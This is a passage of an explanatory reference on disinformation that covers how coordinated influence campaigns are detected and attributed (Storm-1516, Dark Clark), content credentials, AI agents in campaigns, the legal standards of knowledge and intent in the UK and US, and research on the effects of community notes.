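The crudest versions were best at finding the campaigns, even though they count every shared daily rhythm as a sign of coordination. Iannucci and colleagues suspect a flaw in the benchmark data. The accounts in these archives did not disguise their activity by matching ordinary users' timing, perhaps because the platform mostly caught the ones that were easy to detect.

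### How often the methods are wrong

In *Unmasking the Web of Deceit* (2023), Luceri, Pantè and colleagues used 49 million tweets from accounts that Twitter had already labeled as linked to state-backed campaigns. They compared those accounts with ordinary users who discussed the same topics at the same time. The campaigns came from China, Cuba, Egypt and the United Arab Emirates, Iran, Russia and Venezuela.

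Keeping only the strongest similarities, with cut-offs from earlier studies, did little better than guessing (an AUC of 0.5). The AUC ranged from 0.47 to 0.61 depending on the behaviour compared, and tuning the cut-offs raised it to between 0.52 and 0.72. No single behaviour worked for every campaign. Identical sequences of hashtags, for example, connected 82% of the Cuban campaign accounts but only 17% of the Chinese ones.

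Combining five behaviours and measuring how central each account was in the resulting network worked better, with an average AUC of 0.83. A classifier trained on labelled accounts from all the countries did better still, with a precision of 0.95 (about one in twenty flagged accounts belonged to an ordinary user) and a recall of 0.70 (it missed three in ten campaign accounts). Campaign accounts made up about 6% of the data, so a larger share of its flags would be wrong on a platform where such accounts are rarer.

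Those error rates also depend on Twitter's labels being correct, and Twitter did not disclose how it identified the accounts. New campaigns may be harder to find. *On the Detection of Disinformation Campaign Activity with Network Analysis* (2020) reports that its classifier did worse on previously unseen campaigns and when legitimate communities were active.

On 26 campaigns, Iannucci and colleagues' program reached a median F1 of 0.62 for reposts, its best result for a single kind of action. The best earlier method had reached 0.39 on the same campaigns. The comparison is imperfect, partly because the researchers gave their program the number of campaign accounts to find.

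In nearly every case, the program found a group more tightly connected than chance would produce, whether or not that group was the campaign. When it combined all seven kinds of action, the median share of campaign accounts in the group it returned was between 4% and 22%, depending on how it modelled chance. An investigator who took a dense cluster as proof of a campaign would therefore have accused mostly ordinary users.

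Comparison with ordinary users can also overturn a result. Luceri and colleagues saw hints of cooperation between states in their data. According to Iannucci and colleagues, once a 2025 study by Pantè and others included ordinary accounts, it found no statistical evidence of the cooperation that earlier work had suggested.

### What coordination does not prove

Pacheco and colleagues say that their method does not identify intent. Among accounts posting about the 2019 Hong Kong protests, it found three clusters that shared the same images. One supported the protesters and two opposed them, but the similarity scores don't show whether any of them was deceiving people. Coordination need not involve deception, since activists often agree on a hashtag in public, and fans of a band may do the same to promote a new song.

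Coordination and falsehood together are not enough to identify disinformation. The largest cluster that Pacheco and colleagues found on one day before the 2018 American midterm elections consisted of 404 accounts posting through Backfire Trump, an app that sent the president a tweet whenever gun violence killed someone. Some of the claims were apparently wrong, because they did not match the records of the Gun Violence Archive, a non-profit organisation. But the obvious explanation is that people who wanted stricter gun laws had let an app post for them.

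Real campaigns also attract people who believe them. Alliance4Europe describes how the Russian campaign Storm-1516 spread stories against Moldova's ruling party through fake accounts and real pro-Russian influencers. Both kinds of account could end up in one cluster. In Ashby, the neighbour would be in the operator's cluster if she reshared enough of his posts.

A campaign's content can also be true. OpenAI described a campaign of Chinese origin that amplified existing public concerns about energy prices and the local effects of data centres. Someone who reshared one of its posts may simply have been worried about their electricity bill.

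A network of fake accounts deceives people about who is speaking and how many people agree, which is different from deceiving them about the claim itself. If the operator's thousand invented residents all posted the correct closing time for the polls, readers would have accurate information even though they mistook the residents for real people. Proof that an account is fake makes it more likely that its owner is also lying about the polls, but showing that they are lying still requires separate evidence.

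### From a cluster to an operator

Investigators look beyond the posts to find out who is behind a campaign. *Uncovering the digital infrastructure behind Russian interference in Armenian elections* (2026), by the digital forensics group DFRLab, examines 45 campaigns against Armenia that ran before its June 2026 parliamentary elections and were attributed to Storm-1516. Some X accounts posted nearly the same wording across 8 to 12 of the campaigns. DFRLab warns that journalists covering the same event also use the same names and terms, so it set a high threshold for similarity and looked for further evidence in the websites.

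It sorted that evidence by strength. A shared email address or tracking account is hard to explain as a coincidence, because someone chose to use it on both sites. A shared server address or identical images provide some support. A shared hosting company provides almost none by itself, since thousands of unrelated customers use the same company.

Eighteen Armenian-language sites gave their images random-looking names made from the same restricted set of letters and digits. DFRLab found no publicly available tool that produces such names, and none of the 43 other Armenian news sites it checked used them. On 13 May, 15 of the 18 sites published the same article with the same image file within about 45 minutes. In the article, unnamed American journalists accused Prime Minister Nikol Pashinyan of "economic terrorism". DFRLab also could not find real journalists matching bylines on several of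 the sites.

The same methods can also clear an outlet suspected of taking part in a campaign. Several established Turkish outlets had published stories that Storm-1516 accounts then promoted as "Turkish media reports". DFRLab found no meaningful technical links between the outlets and did not establish that they were taking part. If it had looked only at shared content, it might have counted them as part of the campaign.

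Payments can connect an account to a campaign, though the evidence for them is weaker. An X user posted a screenshot of an apparent offer of €100 to share a Storm-1516 video, and VIGINUM, the French agency that monitors foreign digital interference, separately reported that the operators paid accounts. DFRLab concludes with "moderate confidence" that some accounts may have been paid. A payment would explain why someone posted a video, but the person could still have believed it.

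### Content credentials

Image files can contain metadata about their history. Two of the Armenian sites had images with identical Adobe document identifiers and creation times minutes apart, which suggests a shared source, but ordinary metadata is easy to change.

Content credentials are a more secure form of provenance. A camera, editing program or AI tool writes a record of how it made or changed a file. It then computes a hash, a short code that changes if the file does, and signs the record and the hash with a secret key. Anyone can use the matching public key to check who signed the record and whether the file has changed since.

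If Ashby's election office signed an image of its notice, a reader could confirm that the version with "8 p.m." came from the office. The check would fail if the operator changed the time to 6 p.m. and left the credentials attached. If he removed them, readers would learn little from their absence, because many genuine images have no credentials and sharing a picture often strips them out.

A photograph with valid credentials can still have a false caption. For example, a real photograph of a long queue at one polling station can appear above the false claim that every station has closed. Credentials come closest to evidence of intent when they contradict what people say about their own work, such as when someone claims to have taken a photograph that an AI tool made. Someone who found the same picture online may never have looked at its credentials.

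### Stating who is responsible, and how sure one is

DFRLab's website evidence supports common control of the Armenian-language sites but does not by itself identify who controls them. Attributing a network to the person or state responsible usually involves combining several kinds of evidence. For example, investigators using a NATO framework examine behaviour and political context before reaching a final assessment. A framework from EU DisinfoLab (2026) groups recurring behaviours, tools and tactics into an "information manipulation set". Investigators can use such a set to link new activity to an earlier campaign before they know who ordered either.

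French officials use four criteria to identify foreign digital interference, according to Vie publique, a government information site. The activity must potentially harm the nation's fundamental interests, involve manifestly inaccurate or misleading content, spread that content (or aim to spread it) deliberately and on a massive scale by artificial or automated means, and involve a foreign state or other foreign body. Fact-checking mainly helps with the second criterion, while the others require evidence about the people and methods behind the content.

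VIGINUM concluded that Storm-1516 met the criteria. The French Foreign Ministry's *France strongly condemns Russian actors and their intermediaries* (2025) attributes 77 campaigns to the network and calls it a Russian creation. But it says only that the network is "reportedly linked" to individuals and organisations in Russia, some of them close to the government.

Investigators may be able to show that a network is deceptive without knowing who paid for it. IRIS (2026), a French research institute, reports that VIGINUM could not identify from open sources any sponsor of Rokh Solis, an operation aimed at France's municipal elections in March 2026.

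Accused organizations may also dispute the findings. In August 2026, OpenAI banned ChatGPT accounts that it said Russian operators had used to promote the Burke Institute, a supposed think tank. Fortune (2026) reports that the institute's site listed experts who had died before the institute existed, and that OpenAI had found dozens of articles attributed to the wrong authors. The institute said that it was legitimate and that other people's use of its work did not prove cooperation. That is a fair point about the people who cite it, but it does not explain why the site listed experts who were already dead.

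### Storm-1516: fabricated stories with millions of views

Several independent kinds of evidence strongly suggest that Storm-1516 was deliberate. Its fabricated stories appeared on sites with apparently invented journalists, and some of the sites had taken over the addresses of former Armenian businesses. Honest error could explain one person sharing a false story, but not a whole network of sites built this way. This is evidence about the intent of whoever built the network, and much less about the intent of users who shared its stories.

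AI made some of the work easier. Meduza (2026), an independent Russian news outlet, reports that Ukrainian intelligence says a unit of Russia's military intelligence service paid for the group's servers and for AI tools to produce fake news. Ukraine is at war with Russia, so the claim deserves some caution. DFRLab also found untranslated Russian words in otherwise fluent Armenian articles on three sites in the English- and French-branded network, which suggests automated translation.

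Fact-checkers helped expose the campaign early. EDMO, a European organization that studies disinformation, says that the fact-checking project Facta had repeatedly debunked the campaign's stories and reported on its network before VIGINUM published its findings in May 2025. Investigators can also start from debunked stories and collect the accounts and sites that spread them.

In a sample of 15 campaigns against Armenia, DFRLab counted 475 posts with over 149.5 million views and 175,781 interactions such as likes and replies, or about one interaction for every 850 views. One user can account for several views, and these figures don't measure how many people believed the stories. Because 91% of the posts were in English, DFRLab thinks the main aim was to change how outsiders saw Armenia, not to sway Armenian voters directly.

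### Dark Clark: a true story with a hidden cause

OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published in October 2026, describes a Russian campaign in Latin America that the company calls Dark Clark. The operators mostly used ChatGPT to write reports for their superiors, according to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026). These reports are similar to the internal emails that Eugene Kiely of FactCheck.org wanted to see before calling a false claim a lie.

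In one report, the operators claimed to have impersonated a regional education authority in Peru and tricked schools into holding activities about Ukraine. The activities featured Stepan Bandera, a nationalist leader whose movement sided with the Nazis and killed Poles and Jews. A Peruvian outlet reported that one such event took place. After a Polish news report about it, a far-right Polish member of the European Parliament suggested banning people who professed support for Bandera from entering the country.

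If a fact-verification system were asked whether a Peruvian school had held the event, it could correctly answer "supported". The deception was about who had arranged the event. Anyone who reported only that it had happened was telling the truth, and the school had apparently been deceived too.

The operators also ran a front called the Social Research Center, which hired people in Latin America. Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, reports that these employees seem to have researched in good faith, without knowing that they were working for Russians. Much of what the centre published appeared to be their original work. Tracing an article to the centre would therefore reveal something about the people who ran it, but would not show that the article's author was lying.

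Fact-checking had a clearer role with the campaign's forgeries. According to Antoniuk, the operators had ChatGPT write supposed leaks and scripts for audio recordings, and some of the falsehoods spread far enough that fact-checkers examined them and officials denied them. Fact-checking can show that a document is fake, but the evidence linking the forgeries to this campaign came from the operators' use of ChatGPT. A leaked internal plan can be excellent evidence of intent, but leaks can be forged, so investigators first have to establish that the plan is genuine.

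OpenAI said the evidence suggested links to an organisation known as Politology or La Compania, but it did not attribute the campaign to a specific group. The organisation is reportedly a successor to the influence operations of Yevgeny Prigozhin, the late head of the Wagner mercenary group. The internal reports are better evidence of what the operators wanted than of what they achieved, because the operators also took credit for events they had not caused.

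No single audience figure captures the campaign's reach. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026) reports that OpenAI rated it Category 5, the first operation it had disrupted at that level. NPR reports that one of the operations in the reports seemed to be the widest-reaching OpenAI had seen because a political figure had responded publicly. This measures how far a story travelled, but not how many people read or believed it.

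AI-generated fakes were a minority of the operators' work. An Iranian operation that OpenAI exposed at the same time relied more on AI to produce content for the public. It placed nearly 100 articles by seven invented journalists in about a dozen outlets, one of which had almost 2 million Facebook followers, but its batches of social media comments attracted few likes, views or replies. A search for large groups of similar posts could have found the comments, but probably not the long articles, which mattered more.

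A campaign can publish a lot and still reach few people. Another AI-assisted campaign, Stop News, published under the brand Newstop Africa. OpenAI (2025) found that the brand's main X account had 172 followers and that none of its posts seemed to have more than four retweets. DiResta (2026) points out in *Production, Persuasion, and Power* that even when many people see a campaign, its effect on their opinions is uncertain.

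### Campaigns run by AI agents

In these cases, people ran the campaigns and used AI for some of the work. AI agents could also run the accounts themselves, choosing what to post and whom to answer. Whether this makes a campaign harder to detect depends on what investigators examine.

Single messages provide little evidence of a campaign. *LLM Agents Make Collective Belief Dynamics Programmable* (2026) cites a finding that people recognise AI-written text only 50% to 52% of the time, about the same as guessing. Detection software does much better on long texts, but most social media posts are short. In a debate simulated for the paper, adding 80 AI agents opposed to capitalism raised the share of opposition by 33.2%. The same number of agents had a smaller effect, 12.5%, in a debate about abortion. The other participants were also AI models, so the experiment does not show that real people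 would change their minds as readily.

Groups of agents may still stand out. *Behavior Change as a Signal for Identifying Social Media Manipulation* (2026) compared 1,140 coordinated AI bots with 1,140 human accounts. Individual bots could look normal, but as a group they posted and interacted in very similar ways. This is encouraging for detecting coordination, but the bots came from one dataset, and later agents may behave less alike. *IO Factory* (2026) warns of coordinated campaigns that look scattered when investigators examine accounts separately, with evidence spread over several platforms that outsiders cannot fully see.

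AI agents also make coordination harder to interpret. *Optimal and heuristic strategies for evaluating the influence of coordinated behavior* (2026) cites evidence that they can reproduce the coordination patterns of real campaigns without direct human control. If two agents start promoting the same false story, their similarity alone does not show that anyone told them to, so an investigator would need to know what instructions their owners gave them.

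Researchers need better tests before they can say how much harder detection has become. Archived campaigns mostly contain accounts that a platform caught, so nobody knows how many it missed. *TeleTwin* (2026) inserts artificial campaigns with fictional stories into data from Telegram, a messaging platform. Researchers therefore know which channels belong to each campaign and can count the ones a detector misses. However, artificial campaigns may differ from real ones.

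Using a company's AI model can also expose an operator. Darren Linvill, who studies influence operations at Clemson University, told NPR that the Russians behind Dark Clark used AI as a shortcut and that this helped get them caught. OpenAI could see the reports they wrote with ChatGPT, which no analysis of public posts would have uncovered. An operator who runs a freely available model on their own computer leaves no record with an AI company.

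## Which responses require knowing intent

Evidence of a poster's intent is often missing, so it matters which responses require it. Ashby's election office can correct the false closing time without knowing anything about the person who posted it, but a prosecutor who wants to charge that person has to prove what they knew or wanted.

| Response | What someone has to establish first | Clerk | Neighbour | Operator |
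|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correction or context note | The post is false or misleading | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Removing a network of accounts | The accounts are fake or hide who runs them | No | No | Yes |
| Calling the poster a liar in public | The poster knew the claim was false | No | No | Yes |
| Prosecution for a false communication (UK) | The poster knew the claim was false and meant to cause psychological or physical harm | No | No | Only if he meant to cause that kind of harm |
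| Prosecution for undue influence on an election (UK) | The poster set out to deceive people about how the election runs, in order to stop or sway votes | No | No | Yes |

In the last three columns, the facts about each person are assumed to be known. In a real case, someone would have to find them out, and doing so gets harder further down the table.

### Corrections and platform rules

"Polls in Ashby close at 8 p.m." is an accurate reply to all three posts, and it accuses nobody. X's Community Notes system attaches replies like this to posts. Volunteers propose a note, and X displays it if contributors who have disagreed in the past broadly agree that it is helpful. Meta now has a similar system on Facebook, Instagram and Threads, and YouTube and TikTok are testing their own, according to *Community-based fact-checking does not detectably reduce subsequent misleading posting by corrected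 users* (Chuai, Renault and colleagues, 2026). These systems respond to a post's content rather than the poster's intent. Their main weakness is that few proposed notes ever appear and agreement takes time, so a note about polling hours could easily arrive after the polls have closed.

People can do a lot about false information without settling anyone's intent, as happened in the 2016 American presidential election. Shortly before the vote, images circulated online that falsely told Hillary Clinton's supporters they could vote by text message. On 29 October her campaign contacted the company that ran its texting software, and the next day that company contacted the firm that controlled the number in the images. Douglass Mackey, a pro-Trump Twitter user with a large following, posted two of the images and reposted a third on 1 and 2 November. Twitter at first told a user who reported him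 that the post broke no rules. After press coverage, it decided that the images broke its rules, removed them and suspended his account.

Platforms' rules on voting differ in whether they mention a purpose. In 2025, Meta's Community Standards called for removing misinformation about when, where and how to vote, whatever the poster's motive. YouTube's elections policy covered content intended to mislead voters about these points, as well as false claims that could seriously discourage voting. X's civic integrity policy prohibited using the service in order to interfere with elections. Under a literal reading of these rules, the clerk's post breaks Meta's but not X's, and it breaks YouTube's only if it could seriously discourage voting. The difference may be small in practice, because a moderator who sees only the post has to guess its purpose from its content.

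Networks fall under separate rules. Meta's policy on inauthentic behaviour, for example, concerns accounts that mislead people about who runs them. Investigators can establish that deception from the evidence described in the previous section. The operator's thousand invented residents would break such a rule whatever they posted.

### The European Union's definition and code

The European Commission's 2020 European Democracy Action Plan defines disinformation as false or misleading content that someone spreads with the intention to deceive or to secure economic or political gain, and that may cause public harm. Either intention is enough, so this is wider than the working definition used so far. It could include a website that publishes false stories for advertising money and doesn't care whether anyone believes them, but it excludes the clerk and the neighbour.

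The EU's code of conduct uses "disinformation" broadly, to include misinformation shared in good faith, influence operations and foreign interference. This makes sense because the code mostly sets out what companies will do about their own services. A platform can improve its labels or stop advertising from funding false stories without knowing whether the people who spread them meant to deceive.

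Companies and other organisations sign disinfocode.eu's *Code of Conduct on Disinformation* (2025) voluntarily. The code began in 2018 and has had formal status under the Digital Services Act, the EU's main law on online platforms, since 1 July 2025. According to the European Commission, following the code in full may count as an appropriate way for the largest platforms and search engines to reduce risk, and their yearly independent audits will cover their commitments. Google, Meta, Microsoft and TikTok report under the code. X did not agree to the change in status, though the other major platforms did, according to Agence Europe's *Code of Practice on Disinformation becomes an integral part of European Digital Services Act*.

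### When the law requires knowledge or intent

Britain's *Online Safety Act 2023* created an offence of false communications, which has been in force in England, Wales and Northern Ireland since January 2024. Under section 179, a person commits it by sending a message if

- the message conveys information that the person knows to be false,
- the person intends it to cause "non-trivial psychological or physical harm" to a likely audience, and
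- the person has no reasonable excuse for sending it.

The likely audience includes anyone who could be expected to see the message after others shared it. Sharing someone else's post also counts as sending a message, so the neighbour could commit the offence if she knew that the closing time was wrong and wanted to hurt someone. She does not know that it is wrong or that it could do harm, so she is innocent, and so is the clerk.

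The operator may also escape liability. He knows that his claim is false, but he wants people to miss a vote, and losing a vote may not count as psychological or physical harm. The offence also would not cover his post about early-voting sites, because that post is true. Recognised news publishers are exempt even if they know a claim is false. Section 179 therefore covers only part of what this reference calls disinformation.

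Prosecutions seem to be rare. The Free Speech Union, a campaign group critical of the law, cites figures the *Telegraph* obtained from prosecutors. Of 292 people charged with communications offences under the new regime, 23 faced a charge of sending a false communication. The figures don't show whether this is because such messages are rare, knowledge and intent are hard to prove, or prosecutors have other priorities.

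An older law fits the operator better. Section 114A of the *Representation of the People Act 1983*, which took effect in November 2023, makes it a corrupt practice to do anything "designed to deceive a person" about how an election is run in order to get someone to vote a certain way or not to vote, or to otherwise interfere with their free use of the vote. (It does not apply to local elections in Scotland or Wales.) The section does not mention falsehood. If Ashby were in England, the operator's accurate election-day post about early-voting sites could break this law just as his false one could, if a court was satisfied that he had designed it to deceive. The clerk's false post would not break it. A fact-verification system would label the operator's accurate post "supported" and the clerk's "refuted", the reverse of their position under section 114A.

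Even proof of bad intent may not be enough. A jury convicted Mackey of conspiring against other people's right to vote, but the US Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit reversed the conviction in *United States v. Mackey* (2025). The law he was charged under applies only when two or more people conspire, so posting the images on his own would not have broken it, even if he meant to cheat people of their votes.

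The government's best evidence came from private message groups. In one, called the War Room, members discussed making a similar hoax more believable, for instance by complaining that Trump supporters could not vote by text. Such messages are good evidence of what their writers wanted, but the government did not show that Mackey had read them. He testified that he had muted the group, which produced more than 600 messages a day, and the government did not contest that he had downloaded his two images from a public message board. Similar posts do not prove an agreement, a warning researchers also give about coordination.

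### Actual malice and the risk of accusing someone

American defamation law also considers the speaker's state of mind, at least when the target is a public official. Under the US Supreme Court's decision in *New York Times Co. v. Sullivan* (1964), an official who sues over a false and damaging statement about official conduct has to prove "actual malice". This means that the speaker knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was true, and it does not require ill will.

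The case arose from a newspaper advertisement about the treatment of civil rights protesters in Montgomery, Alabama. Among other errors, the advertisement said that the police had arrested Martin Luther King seven times, when the number was four, and that someone had padlocked a college dining hall to starve students into submission, which never happened. L. B. Sullivan, the city commissioner who supervised the police, won $500,000 from an Alabama jury. The state's highest court thought that malice could be inferred, partly because the *Times* had articles in its own files showing the allegations were false. Nobody at the newspaper had checked those articles. The manager who approved the advertisement testified that he knew of no reason to doubt it and that respected people had endorsed it.

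The Supreme Court found this evidence insufficient. A modern fact-verification system with access to the newspaper's archive might have refuted several of the sentences in seconds, but its verdicts would not have proved actual malice. However, if an editor had seen those verdicts before publication and printed the advertisement anyway, a record of that would be evidence of what the editor knew.

The posts about Ashby defame nobody, so the standard does not apply to them. If all three people had instead written, "The head of Ashby's election office is closing the polls at 6 to help her party," she could sue them for defamation. In an American court, she would probably lose against the clerk and the neighbour, who believed the claim, but could win against the operator if she could prove that he had made it up.

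The standard has critics. In June 2026 the Supreme Court declined to reconsider it in a case the lawyer Alan Dershowitz had brought against CNN, over the dissents of Justices Clarence Thomas and Neil Gorsuch, as Quinn reports in *Supreme Court turns away Alan Dershowitz's defamation case against CNN*.

People who are not public figures can usually win libel cases with weaker proof, such as evidence of carelessness. In August 2026 the *New York Times* lost a libel case for the first time in more than 60 years, when a former college basketball player won $9.25 million over a false report that he had been at the scene of a fatal shooting. The difference between public and private figures mattered in that defeat, according to the media critic Kennedy, in *Times v. Sullivan*. That difference also makes it risky to treat a refuted claim as a lie. A website that publicly called the clerk a liar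 based only on a "refuted" label would be making a damaging factual claim about a private person on poor evidence. Fact-checkers can avoid this risk by not using the word "lie".

### Choosing claims by the harm they could do

Fact-checkers can check only a small share of the false claims in circulation. Giving priority to probable lies would require them to judge the intent behind claims before checking them. Cunliffe-Jones (2026), in *Fact-checking what matters*, proposes choosing claims by their potential for harm instead. He developed the method from 250 claims that fact-checkers had found inaccurate or misleading, comparing false claims that had harmful effects with similar ones that did not. He defines harm as an injury that others could verify, such as illness, violence or financial loss, which excludes a false belief or a moment of anger on its own.

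His model asks whether

1. the claim, if people believe it, gives them a substantively false understanding,
2. enough people believe it to cause a particular harm, and
3. those people have the ability and the motivation to act on it, now or after hearing it repeated.

How many people must believe a falsehood for it to cause harm depends on the harm. Thousands of people believed the "Pizzagate" conspiracy theory about a Washington restaurant, but it took only one of them to attack the place. A boycott or a changed election result requires many more. Sometimes belief is unnecessary, as when someone uses a false headline as bait to spread a computer virus.

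The post about Ashby's closing time would get a high priority on election day. It is wrong about the one detail that matters, residents have little reason to doubt it, and anyone who finishes work at 6 can act on it by going home. The same post would get a low priority a week after the election. The operator's true post about early-voting sites also passes the first test, because the model includes accurate statements that create a false understanding out of context. None of these assessments depends on whether the clerk or the operator wrote the post.

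Cunliffe-Jones and colleagues used this model to assess 112 British fact-checks of content that AI had made or might have made. They judged that 46 items had the potential to cause or contribute to a specific harm and that the other 66 had little or no such potential. The most common reason, in 24 cases, was that too few people believed the claim. In another 19, the topic was trivial. Some of the 66 checks may still have had other benefits, such as teaching readers how to spot a fake.

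Nobody has yet shown that the judgments are right. Researchers at the University of Wisconsin-Madison studied a 2024 trial and concluded that the process can help fact-checkers concentrate on urgent claims, but that does not show that its predictions are accurate. Cunliffe-Jones himself says that someone still needs to test whether different people apply the criteria consistently, and that independent researchers need to compare the model's predictions with what happened. That comparison will be difficult, because a successful fact-check may prevent the harm that the model predicted.

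### Should intent count at all?

Intent can matter to the total harm a false claim does, even when the harm to each person misled is the same. The simplest argument for ignoring intent is that a resident who goes home because of the clerk's mistake loses the same vote as one the operator fooled. Research on vaccine stories on Facebook supports this argument, since accurate reporting by a mainstream newspaper probably discouraged more people from getting vaccinated than all the flagged misinformation did. But the operator can do more harm overall than a clerk who makes one mistake, because the operator has a thousand accounts and can try again with better wording.

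People are also bad at judging motives. In the studies that Bond and DePaulo combined, people distinguished lies from truths only slightly better than chance. Moderators may also be quicker to see deceit in people whose politics they dislike, but few datasets record whether annotators agree with the texts they judge, so the size of any such bias is hard to estimate.

The argument for weighing intent is that it may predict what a person will do next. An honest sharer may accept a correction and be more careful, which makes punishment unnecessary, but someone running a disinformation operation will look for a way around enforcement. Earlier research that Chuai and colleagues review gives some support to a gentle approach. Users who learn why a platform removed their content can commit fewer violations afterwards, while temporary bans can lead people to post more, and lower-quality, content.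 People are also more likely to delete their post once a community note appears on it. But in a field experiment on X, people whom researchers directly corrected for sharing false political news went on to repost content that was less reliable, more partisan and more toxic.

### What corrected users did next

Chuai and colleagues studied whether people post differently after a community note appears on one of their posts. They compared 29,049 posts with displayed notes, from October 2022 to June 2024, with 28,886 similar posts for which contributors had proposed a note that X never displayed. The posts came from 19,854 accounts. For each post, the researchers counted the author's original posts, excluding replies and reposts, in the four weeks before and after the note appeared. For posts without a displayed note, they used the equivalent time after publication.

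The method is called difference-in-differences. In its simplest form,

effect = (corrected authors' posts after ÷ before) / (other authors' posts after ÷ before) − 1

If corrected authors went from 10 posts a week to 11 and uncorrected authors did the same, the note's effect would be zero, because something else must explain the rise.

The main analysis covered each author's first correction. The estimated effect on the number of posts was −0.1% (95% confidence interval −2.7% to 2.6%). To check whether the posts became more accurate, the researchers had a GPT model classify them as misleading or not. In the four days after a correction, there were 3.8% more misleading posts than expected, but the interval ran from −0.7% to 8.4%, so the true change could be zero. A large overall improvement looks unlikely.

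The quarter of accounts that had scored highest for misleading content before the correction behaved differently, publishing 10.2% more posts afterwards. Their misleading posts rose by an estimated 8.3% over four weeks, though this result was no longer statistically significant once the researchers adjusted for the number of comparisons. The share of their posts that was misleading did not detectably change, so they seem to have posted more of both misleading and other content.

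The study did not measure intent, so it does not show that honest people ignore corrections and deceivers defy them. A sincere believer in a conspiracy theory would get a high misleadingness score, and a careful disinformation operator might not. An overall result near zero could also hide an improvement among honest people. Suppose 90 honest authors together publish 30 misleading posts a month, and 10 operators publish 300. If corrections halve the honest authors' posts to 15 and the operators increase theirs by 5% to 315, the total stays at 330. The clerk in Ashby may never have posted a falsehood before, so even a complete change in his habits would barely show up in such data.

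The study has other limitations. X did not choose at random which posts got a note, so the two groups may have differed in ways the researchers could not observe. They could not tell whether the people who wrote the posts had read the notes. The data exclude accounts that were suspended, deleted or private at the time of collection, and some of the most determined deceivers may be among them. Because the main outcomes exclude reposts, the study provides little evidence about people like the neighbour, who mostly pass on what others write.

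The results make it less likely that corrections reform most of the people who receive them, but they don't show that honest and dishonest posters respond alike. Testing that would require a group of posters whose intent the researchers already knew, and attempts to predict intent have also lacked such a group.

Platforms could instead act on repeated corrections. About 36% of the corrected accounts had notes on more than one post, and they received 76% of all corrections. A platform could show these accounts' posts to fewer people without deciding whether anyone had lied. This would affect some sincere believers, but limiting their reach is easier to justify than publicly accusing them or charging them with a crime. Chuai and colleagues add that accounts treated this way would need a way to appeal and protection against mistaken or coordinated corrections. Without that protection, the operator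 could use his thousand accounts to get notes attached to the neighbour's accurate posts.
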